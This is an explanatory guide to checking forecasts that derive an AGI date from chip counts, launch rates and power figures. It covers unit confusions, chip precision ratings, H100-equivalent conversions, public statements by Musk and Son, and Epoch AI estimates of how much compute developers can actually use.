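# How to check forecasts that derive a date for AGI from chip counts and launch rates

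## What the forecast claims and which quantities it uses

A hardware-based forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) derives a date from a count of computing equipment. AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The forecaster adds up AI chips, planned data centres or the satellites that a rocket company intends to launch, and converts the total into a speed of calculation. The forecast date is the year in which that speed will reach an estimate of what a human-level mind needs. Some of these forecasts are a single sentence, while others are long and careful, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which spread its answer over decades of possible dates.

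One-sentence versions of these forecasts are hard to judge, mostly because they mix quantities that only look alike. They combine gigawatts with operations per second, or one year's additions with a running total, and often leave out the step from an amount of computing to AGI. The target also varies. *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) defines AGI as a system that can autonomously do virtually anything a human professional can do, while the investor Masayoshi Son gives dates for "artificial super intelligence", which is a good deal more capable. Unless the forecaster picks a definition, nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast came true.

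### Amounts, speeds and stocks

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in enormous numbers. FLOP measures work done and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day and 3.2e22 in a year. A total can be compared with a speed only if a length of time is given.

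AI developers use hardware for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs a huge quantity of data through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes weeks or months, and the relevant measure is the total amount of computation, in FLOP. Inference means running an existing model, and the relevant measure is FLOP/s, because speed determines how many copies can work at once. Estimates of the human brain's computing power are usually speeds too, so a comparison with brains applies directly to inference but needs further argument to apply to training.

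Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous devrandom calculates the difference for Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, produces about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second when it runs a model of that size. If each copy needs to produce 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies, and the training cluster can run about 1.2 million.

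Stocks and additions are just as easy to confuse. A stock is what exists at a given moment, and an addition is what arrives over a year. Suppose a company gradually increases its launches and reaches a pace of 100 gigawatts (GW) of computing a year at the start of December 2030. By the end of that month it has launched about 8 GW at that pace, plus whatever it launched earlier. "A hundred gigawatts a year by 2030" could therefore mean a tenth as much total launched capacity as "a hundred gigawatts by 2030". Neither phrase states an amount of computation, because a gigawatt is a unit of electrical power and the number of operations it can support depends on the chips.

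Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach a given result. If the methods of 2028 need a tenth of the computation that the methods of 2026 needed, then 1e27 FLOP in 2028 can achieve as much as 1e28 FLOP in 2026. Researchers call the larger number effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. An effective-compute figure is meaningless without its base year, and it can't be calculated from chip counts alone.

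### Two routes from chips to a date

In the comparison form, the forecaster claims that the world's chips equal N human brains, so AGI is due. N is the chips' total computing speed divided by the speed of one brain. If the chips run at 1e21 FLOP/s in total and a brain at 1e15, N is one million. The forecaster takes the year from the source of the chip total, normally a construction plan, because the division doesn't produce one.

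In the crossing form the year comes out of the calculation itself. Available computation A grows g-fold every year, and the forecaster wants to know when it reaches a requirement R. After T years the available amount is A multiplied by g T times over, so the crossing comes when

A × g^T = R

Dividing both sides by A and taking logarithms gives

T = log(R/A) / log(g)

The logarithms can use any base, provided the numerator and denominator use the same one. If a developer can put 1e27 FLOP into a training run today, the requirement is 1e30 FLOP, and the compute available for a run grows fourfold a year, then R/A is 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, and 3 ÷ 0.602 is 4.98, so the developer reaches the requirement in about five years. Repeated multiplication confirms this, since five years of fourfold growth increase compute by a factor of 1,024.

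The fourfold growth in this example might come from physical computation doubling each year while the computation needed for a fixed result halves. In that case A is effective compute, and R has to refer to the same base year. With physical computation alone, g is 2 and the wait is ten years. The algorithmic gain can be counted as growth in A or as a fall in R, but including it in both would count it twice. If A is already larger than R, T is negative, which means that A passed R at some earlier date and either AGI exists or R was not enough to produce it.

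A reader can dispute each number in a crossing forecast because all the inputs are visible. But T is only the time at which one quantity equals another, so the claim that AGI appears at T needs its own support.

### What Musk and Son have said

Elon Musk has given some very large hardware totals for orbital data centres, which are satellites, or groups of satellites, that carry AI chips and run on sunlight. Fortune (2026) reported that on 2 February 2026, as his rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI, Musk wrote that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* repeats the plan's calculation that a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts (kW) of computing power per ton, would add 100 GW of AI capacity annually. It also describes hourly launches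 carrying 200 tons each.

Three days later Musk gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, Patel's *Elon Musk*, he said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI in 36 months or less, and probably nearer 30. He expected that in five years SpaceX would launch and operate more AI every year than the cumulative total on Earth, which he put at "a few hundred gigawatts per year" and rising. Patel suggested that 100 GW would take on the order of 10,000 launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Musk agreed and said the company was gearing up for 10,000 launches a year, and maybe 20,000 or 30,000. He also discussed how many chips he would have to find if a million tons went to orbit "three or four years from now, something like that". Asked what the satellites would do, he said that "most AI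 will be inference".

Ma (2026), in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, wrote that Musk's five-year prediction would require about 10,000 launches a year. But in the interview, Patel gave that number for 100 GW, so a few hundred gigawatts would take several times as many launches.

These statements cover cost, power and tonnage, and none of them includes a date for AGI. Musk did tell Patel that in maybe five or six years "AI will exceed the sum of all human intelligence", but he was discussing SpaceX's mission and did not derive this from launches. Exceeding the sum of human intelligence is also different from reaching AGI. He has given a date for AGI elsewhere. According to Digital Watch's *xAI could reach AGI by 2026 as the AI race intensifies*, he told xAI's staff that the company could reach AGI as early as 2026, and pointed to the rapid progress of its Grok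 models. The same article mentions that xAI had about 200,000 chips in its Colossus project and planned a million. It does not report that Musk derived the date from the chip count, though a hurried reader could connect the two.

Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has come closer to linking a hardware total to a year. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that artificial super intelligence, 10,000 times smarter than a human brain, would exist by 2035, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024). TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO* reports that it would take more than 200 million chips and $9 trillion of cumulative investment. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* adds a power figure of 400 GW.

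Dividing the total cost and power by the number of chips gives $45,000 and 2 kW per chip, so these totals are at least consistent with each other. The Reuters text gives $900 trillion where the other two give $9 trillion. This is likely a misprint, since it would mean $4.5 million per chip. Techzine also describes the 400 GW as more than the annual power production of the United States, which compares a rate with an amount. The fair comparison is with average American consumption, and 400 GW is less than the roughly 500 GW that Musk gave for it when he spoke to Patel.

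Son's forecast is for superintelligence, so it is not quite an AGI date. He reportedly said superintelligence will *require* the chips, but the reports include no reason why it should arrive once the chips are in place, and no explanation of how he derived the 200 million. Son again didn't show his calculations in 2026, when he told SoftBank's annual conference that AI would cost $5 trillion a year by 2040, as The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* pointed out.

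### A constructed claim, written out as premises

The next claim is constructed. No one published it, and it serves as a worked example of the comparison form:

> "100 GW of AI satellites by the end of 2030 will perform 7.5e23 operations a second, equal to 750 million human brains, and AI will speed research tenfold, so AGI arrives in 2030."

The forecast's hardware figure resembles Musk's, but it treats 100 GW as a total to reach by a deadline, whereas Musk was describing 100 GW added each year. His remarks about satellites did not include a date for AGI.

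A reader can test such a sentence by writing it out as numbered premises, one per line, including those the speaker left out, and marking each line as measured, planned or assumed. *Measured* means that somebody has observed the quantity, as with the 165 orbital launches that Ma gives as SpaceX's record for 2025. *Planned* means that a company or government has announced it. *Assumed* covers estimates, extrapolations and guesses. A line calculated from earlier lines is no more reliable than the least reliable of them.

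| No. | Premise | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites with 100 GW of AI computing are in orbit and working by the end of 2030. | Planned, with an assumed deadline |
| 2 | Each watt yields 7.5e12 operations a second, so the whole fleet performs 7.5e23. | Assumed |
| 3 | The whole fleet is available to whoever is trying to build AGI. | Assumed, unstated |
| 4 | A human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 operations a second. | Assumed |
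| 5 | The fleet equals 750 million brains. | Arithmetic from 2 and 4 |
| 6 | AI makes research ten times faster. | Assumed |
| 7 | Once 750 million brains' worth of hardware exists and research runs ten times faster, somebody has AGI before the year is out. | Assumed, unstated |
| 8 | AGI arrives in 2030. | Conclusion |

Nothing in the right-hand column is measured. That alone does not make the conclusion false, since every forecast concerns things nobody has observed yet, but it does make these the values to check. Premise 1 depends on a design that is still changing. SpaceX's *STARMIND*, a page on its planned AI satellite, lists 70 kW per ton where the February arithmetic had 100, so a million tons would carry 70 GW. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argues that orbital data centres are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, assuming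 no transformative AI arrives first. Premise 2 does not specify the precision of the operations, meaning the number of bits in each number the chips handle, and premise 4 is one of several estimates that differ widely.

Premise 7 is the linking premise, the claim that a given amount of computation is enough to produce AGI. Without it, a hardware total doesn't imply a date. Speakers rarely state it, but there are two ways to find it. One is to look for the word "AGI". In the constructed claim it appears only in the conclusion, after "so", and a conclusion about AGI cannot follow from premises that never mention it. The other is to grant everything the speaker said and imagine a world where all of it is true but AGI doesn't exist. It is easy to imagine one here, where the satellites are up and running at the stated speed and research has sped up, but the satellites spend their time answering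 customers' questions with models that fall short of AGI. The linking premise is whatever sentence would rule out that world. It should go on the list at full strength, because a vague version ("hardware matters a lot") would not imply the date.

Listing the premises separately also shows that the 2030 date comes from the launch plan. If the brain estimate in premise 4 were a hundred times higher, the fleet would equal 7.5 million brains, and if it were a hundred times lower, the fleet would equal 75 billion. In both cases, the forecaster would still give 2030 as the date.

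Patel put the world's existing AI computing at 20 to 25 GW in February 2026. At the constructed claim's rate of 7.5e12 operations per watt, that equals between 150 and 190 million brains. Older chips perform fewer operations per watt, but even a tenth of that rate gives at least 15 million. If hardware equal to one brain were enough to bring about AGI, it would have arrived long ago. The forecaster therefore needs to explain why hardware equal to 750 million brains would bring about AGI when hardware equal to 15 million did not, and the constructed claim includes no explanation.

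If AGI depends on a training run that uses all 100 GW, and the last satellites start operating at the end of December 2030, the run can't begin until 2031. A run of 1e30 FLOP would take about 15 days at 7.5e23 FLOP/s, and longer at the lower speeds that real hardware sustains.

### Running a mind and building one

Dividing a stock of hardware by the needs of one mind is a perfectly good calculation when the question is the right one. Stewart Hunter and Taylor use it to ask how many copies of an AGI could run at the time of its arrival:

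Compute ÷ Inference per AGI = AGI Population

Stewart Hunter and Taylor want to know how many copies of an AGI could run because the effect on society depends on that number. If running AGI takes a lot of compute, there may be only a few copies, and the world just afterwards would look much as it did before. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The calculation assumes that somebody has already built AGI, by whatever means, and gives the size of the resulting population. With the constructed claim's figures, it would give 750 million copies if an AGI exists in 2030 and needs 1e15 FLOP/s to run. The constructed claim mistakenly uses the same division to conclude that AGI will exist, which Stewart Hunter and Taylor had to assume.

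devrandom's estimate for Llama 3 makes the distinction concrete. A cluster of 24,000 chips could run over a million copies of that model at a usable speed, and every copy had the same abilities and the same gaps. The post's title refers to the same point from the other side. A compute overhang, in the definition devrandom adopts, is a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. Anyone who thinks an overhang possible has accepted that the hardware can be there while AGI is not, and so cannot also hold that enough hardware settles the date.

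Hardware for running models can still help developers build better ones. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom allows that a collective of models, each below AGI, might reach AGI together, though each mind would need more hardware. A commenter on the post doubted this because combining many calls to a model had so far brought only small gains in intelligence, even with carefully designed procedures, but expected fully general systems to combine much as people do in organisations. Training also now involves a good deal of inference, since developers have models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts. Musk told Patel that this already makes up most of training. The objection has less force for orbital hardware, at least at first, because Forethought's researchers expect the limited bandwidth between satellites to confine early orbital data centres to inference.

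The linking premise has better support than the count of brains that could run side by side. Cheap computation lets researchers try more ideas, including ones that nobody could afford to test before, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Someone who expects both to continue can reasonably treat hardware growth as evidence that AGI is getting closer. These arguments support a probability of AGI that rises with training computation. To get a single year from that, the forecaster also has to say how much training computation is enough and why, which the brain count does not establish.

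If AGI cannot be built with less than the requirement R, then T in the crossing formula is the earliest possible date, and AGI may come much later or never. If R is enough for somebody to have built AGI by the time it is available, T is the latest date, and AGI may come much earlier. T is the date of AGI itself only if R is both necessary and sufficient. Brain-based figures are weak evidence for either. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough to *run* one kind of mind, once evolution and a childhood have produced it. It does not show that the same amount is enough to find the design, or that a different design would need at least as much. Rejecting premise 7 therefore removes the support for 2030 without showing whether the true date is earlier or later.

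## Converting chip counts into one unit of computation

Premise 2 of the constructed claim converts 100 GW of satellites into 7.5e23 operations per second without specifying the kind of operation. The rated speed of Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI chip, varies by a factor of about 1,500 depending on which kind is counted. A forecaster who adds up chips of different makes has to count the same kind of operation for all of them. If the forecast starts from a power figure, the result also depends on which equipment that figure covers.

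### Bits and rated speed

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, eight bits allow 256, and four bits allow 16. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, some bits set the size of the number, and the rest hold its digits. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. Scientists who run physical simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over billions of steps, but language models can run on much less precise numbers.

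Shorter numbers take up less memory and move around a chip faster, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit on a chip. According to Tirumala and Wong's (2024) presentation of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one processing block completes 4,096 multiplications per clock cycle in 16-bit, 8,192 in 8-bit and 16,384 in 4-bit. But 6-bit numbers run no faster than 8-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chip is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Two 8-bit formats can also differ in speed. Nvidia rates its 72-chip GB300 rack at 720 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations a second, but only 24 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations.

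Ratings also depend on how the manufacturer treats zeros. A developer can set some of a neural network's numbers to zero so that the chip can skip them. An H100 can do this only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, and Nvidia states that skipping them doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units. The sparse rating includes this speedup, so it applies only to networks prepared in this way. The dense rating is safer for a forecast because it doesn't depend on that preparation.

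Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second in 8-bit and 1,979 trillion in 16-bit. According to a footnote, these ratings are for sparse computation, and the dense ratings are half as high. The dense 8-bit rating is thus the same as the sparse 16-bit rating, 1,979 trillion. Anyone who copies "1,979 teraFLOPS" from the 16-bit row and misses the footnote will overstate the chip's dense 16-bit speed by a factor of two.

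The table below gives each chip's peak ratings in trillions of operations per second, from Nvidia's specifications for the H100, the GB200 and Rubin. The Blackwell column is for one of the two AI chips in a GB200 module. Where Nvidia published only a sparse figure for the H100 or GB200, the dense figure is half the sparse one.

| Format | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 40 | 33 |
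| 32-bit | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 5,000 | not listed |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 10,000 | not listed |
| 4-bit, dense | no 4-bit mode | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| 4-bit, sparse | no 4-bit mode | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, speed rose about ninefold in dense 8-bit and fourfold in dense 16-bit, and fell by half in 64-bit. A careless comparison of Rubin's sparse 4-bit rating with the H100's dense 16-bit rating would give a fiftyfold improvement. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2030 would be assuming that number formats can keep shrinking, but there are few bits left to remove.

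### Counting in H100s

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports its totals as H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The rule in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) takes four steps:

1. Take the chip's peak dense speed in 8-bit, either floating-point or integer.
2. If the chip has no 8-bit mode, take its 16-bit speed instead.
3. Divide by the H100's dense 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations a second.
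4. Multiply by the number of chips.

Google's Ironwood chip, the seventh generation of its TPU line, has a peak 8-bit speed of 4,614 trillion operations a second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 2.3, so a million Ironwood chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An imaginary older chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has no 8-bit mode would count as 0.25 of an H100, and a million of them as about 250,000. That is fair for a job that an H100 would do in 8-bit. If the job needs 16 bits, the H100 slows to 990 trillion operations a second, and the older chip counts as about half an H100.

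The rule can also be used to catch mislabelled ratings. Nvidia describes the 8-bit speed of its DGX GB300 system, 720 quadrillion operations a second, as "without sparsity", but this is almost certainly a sparse rating. It would mean 10,000 trillion operations a second per chip, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s, or about 5,000 trillion. Lockwood's reference page on the closely related B200 lists 4,500 trillion dense and 9,000 trillion sparse.

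H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. Chips with the same 8-bit speed can differ in memory size, bandwidth (how fast they read from memory) and software quality, so Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate. The conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for running a finished model, where chips often wait for data from memory.

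Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Musk expects his satellites to do mostly inference, so a count in H100-equivalents could understate how much a newer chip adds to them.

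Total Processing Performance is an alternative measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit width of the number format. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, counts only chips that score at least 4,000. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether one uses its 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations per second or its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. But Rubin scores 64,000 in 16-bit and 140,000 in 8-bit, so the choice of format still matters.

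### From gigawatts to operations

To convert gigawatts into operations, a forecaster first has to know how many chips the power can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI puts its share of the whole server's power, including the ordinary processors and fans, at 1,275 watts, then adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment to get 1,453 watts of IT power. The building also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in transformers and wiring. The ratio of whole-facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 to 1.7. One H100 therefore accounts for roughly 1,600 to 2,500 watts at the electricity meter.

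Dividing 100 GW by 700 watts per chip gives 143 million H100s. Dividing by 1,453 watts of IT power per chip gives 69 million. If the 100 GW covers the whole facility, the number is between 40 and 63 million.

Real fleets contain several generations of chip. Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025 has 1.48 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) for every Blackwell chip, and a Blackwell uses 2,090 watts of IT power. The calculation for such a group is

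1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts

1.48 × 1 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents

and dividing 4.01 by 4,240 watts gives about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt (MW). Other companies' chips were not far off at the time. Epoch AI has 1,009 per MW for Google's TPUs and 754 for Amazon's Trainium2.

OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which can be used to test the method. Multiplying it by 945 H100-equivalents per MW gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's fuller model, which allows for rounding and for delays in installing chips, has a central estimate of 1.74 million and a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, is 1.64 million. Epoch AI gives only a one in ten chance that OpenAI meant whole-facility power, partly because OpenAI would then have just over a million H100-equivalents, which seems too few.

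### Google's comparison with El Capitan

In April 2025, Google mixed number formats in a prominent comparison. Google's *Ironwood* (2025), the blog post that introduced the chip, put a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips at 42.5 exaflops, or 4.25e19 FLOP/s. It called this more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which it put at 1.7 exaflops. That sentence doesn't give a number format for either machine, and only the chart captions mention that Google's speeds are 8-bit peaks.

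Google had divided a theoretical 8-bit peak by El Capitan's measured 64-bit result on High-Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a very large set of equations. Ferreira's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* reported that result as 1.742 exaflops. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the twice-yearly ranking that uses this benchmark, shows that the score had risen to 1.809 exaflops by June 2026, when El Capitan ranked second to a Chinese machine, LineShine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) specifies that these are 64-bit speeds.

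El Capitan also scored 16.7 exaflops on a version of the benchmark that allows shorter numbers, according to Ferreira. The Ironwood pod's advertised speed is about 2.5 times that score, though this still compares a peak with a measurement. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) puts the pod's 16-bit speed at 21.26 exaflops, half the advertised speed. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* argued that the mismatch was hard to explain as an innocent mistake. An AI developer could still reasonably prefer the Ironwood pod, since 64-bit speed is of little use for AI, but the ratio of 24 doesn't measure how much faster the pod would be at any particular task.

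No fixed multiplier would correct comparisons between scores measured at different numerical precisions, because the gain from lower-precision numbers varies by machine. El Capitan's score rose nearly tenfold with lower-precision numbers, while Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, gained only 3.6-fold.

Specialists' figures need the same check. Epoch AI has stated that an H100 is 59 times faster in 8-bit integer than in 32-bit floating-point work. That ratio uses the sparse 8-bit rating (3,958 divided by 67), while the dense rating gives about 30. The choice of number format can also change a policy estimate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China from chips made in 2026 if none were exported or smuggled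 to China. The range depended on whether Blackwell chips were counted at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

### Formats for training and for brains

A chip's 4-bit rating applies only to work that a developer does in 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding errors are large. Tirumala and Wong listed limited accuracy and a narrow range of representable numbers among the difficulties of low precision. Nvidia addresses this by storing a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers, which fits the available values to the range of that block.

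Google's TPUs before Ironwood trained models in 16-bit, and The Next Platform expected Ironwood's 8-bit mode to double training speed. A commenter on that article noted that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, already used an 8-bit format. Nvidia lists a dense 4-bit rating for training on Rubin, so it evidently expects customers to train in 4-bit. The largest American developers publish little about their training formats, so outsiders can't tell how much frontier training in 2025 and 2026 used 4-bit. The dense 8-bit rating is a sensible default for those years, with the dense 16-bit rating as the cautious alternative. For inference, a 4-bit rating may be fair if the model still works well at that precision.

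Estimates of the brain's computation don't specify a number format. A researcher might count the connections between brain cells, multiply by the number of signals each carries per second, and assume some number of FLOP per signal. FLOP is only a counting unit here, because nothing in the brain stores numbers in 8 or 64 bits. Training totals don't specify a format either. The method that Epoch AI describes counts two operations per connection when an example passes through the model, multiplies by three to include the step that adjusts the connections, and then multiplies by the number of examples. The result is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit training.

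At the constructed claim's 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, a Rubin chip equals 50 brains by its sparse 4-bit rating and 17.5 by its dense 8-bit rating, but by its 64-bit rating it takes 30 chips to equal one brain. Signals between brain cells are noisy, which is some reason to think low precision would be enough to imitate them. A forecaster who relies on low precision being enough should list that as a premise separate from the estimate of the brain's speed.

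### The constructed claim in dense 8-bit operations

If the 100 GW in the constructed claim is IT power and the satellites carry Epoch AI's late-2025 mix of chips, the conversion is

100,000 MW × 945 = 94.5 million H100-equivalents

94.5 million × 1.979e15 = 1.9e23 dense 8-bit operations a second

The claimed 7.5e23 is four times as high because the speed was doubled once for 4-bit numbers and again for sparsity. Even with both doublings allowed, it is too high, because about 60 per cent of the chips are Hoppers, which have no 4-bit mode. Using each chip's highest rating, sparse 8-bit for the Hoppers and sparse 4-bit for the Blackwells, gives 6.1e23.

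With the brain estimate unchanged, the corrected fleet equals about 190 million brains instead of 750 million. If the 100 GW also has to power cooling and other equipment, and overheads are the same as in data centres on the ground, the fleet's total falls to between 56 and 86 million H100-equivalents. Satellites shed heat differently, so their overhead could lie outside that range.

A fleet launched towards 2030 would probably carry newer chips, which do more per watt. Nvidia says that a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips and perform 7e20 dense 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, 100 GW would give 7e23, so the claimed 7.5e23 is plausible for later chips, although this relies on a manufacturer's specification for its own design. To use the figure, the forecaster would have to specify the chip generation and dense 8-bit operations in premise 2. Counting the same Rubin chips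 by their sparse 4-bit rating would give 2e24, or two billion brains.

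## From chips sold to computation that can be used

Premise 3 of the constructed claim assumes that whoever is trying to build AGI can use the whole satellite fleet. On the ground, even the largest AI developer has only about a tenth of the world's working AI chips, and it divides them among many jobs. A forecast about training needs a figure for usable compute, which is the computing power that one developer can apply to one task at the speed its chips reach in practice. Deriving that figure from chip sales requires several reductions. Nearly all the public estimates of these reductions come from Epoch AI, and they get rougher at each stage because AI developers disclose less about their work than chipmakers disclose about their revenue.

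### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Few chipmakers publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial data. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from computing hardware among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and converts that revenue into chips using estimated prices. In most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. It leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips, but retirement matters little while sales are growing rapidly. When the stock of chips triples every year, those more than two years old make up only a ninth of the total.

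Chips sold and chips delivered are almost the same in this count, because Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they hand over the hardware. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers, so a delivered chip may not have reached a data centre yet. Epoch AI gives no separate percentage for chips at this stage, but it includes the delay in its estimate of the time between sale and use.

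Epoch AI assumes this lag is between half a quarter and two quarters. Even a lag this short matters when the stock triples in a year, because about 24 per cent of it arrived in the last three months and 42 per cent in the last six. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

There is little evidence on the lag between a chip's sale and its use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months. Applying the same lag to every chip can also mislead. Suppose that a third of all chips start work at once and the others wait a year. If the stock has tripled to 20 million in that year, about 11 million are running,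 but a forecaster who applied a one-year lag to every chip would count fewer than 7 million. Nobody can yet work out how many chips are running by counting data centres, because the sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held only an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute in September 2026.

### Owners and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate estimates for owners and users, counting a rented chip under the cloud company in the first and under the company renting it in the second.

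Adding the users' figures to the owners' counts some chips twice. The five owners' 71 per cent comes to about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which already includes most of the 2.9 million used by OpenAI (1.74 million) and Anthropic (1.19 million). For example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These belong in both Amazon's total as owner and Anthropic's as user, but should be counted only once in a world total.

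The company using a data centre can also change. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names Anthropic as the user in the Colossus 1 entry for September 2024, when xAI was using the site. A forecaster who copied that entry would count the chips as Anthropic's twenty months too early.

The next table gives the user estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each central estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that would be running with a one-quarter lag.

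| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of running chips. A longer lag would raise the percentage, though it would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably includes compute used by smaller developers, by companies that run freely available models, and by systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

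The estimate for OpenAI is less reliable for the end of 2024 than for 2025, because the calculations from power and from cloud spending agree less well. For the end of 2024, power gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and spending gives 506,000. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting them could raise the figure by up to about 25 per cent. OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research, so a forecaster interested in training should leave them out too.

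The estimate for Anthropic comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at between 32 and 67 per cent, and calls its similar range for Meta "pretty rough".

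### Research, customers and a single training run

Epoch AI inferred from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. That left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. Epoch AI gives no uncertainty range for the split. The share also varies by company and year: OpenAI's research share was higher in 2024, and Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

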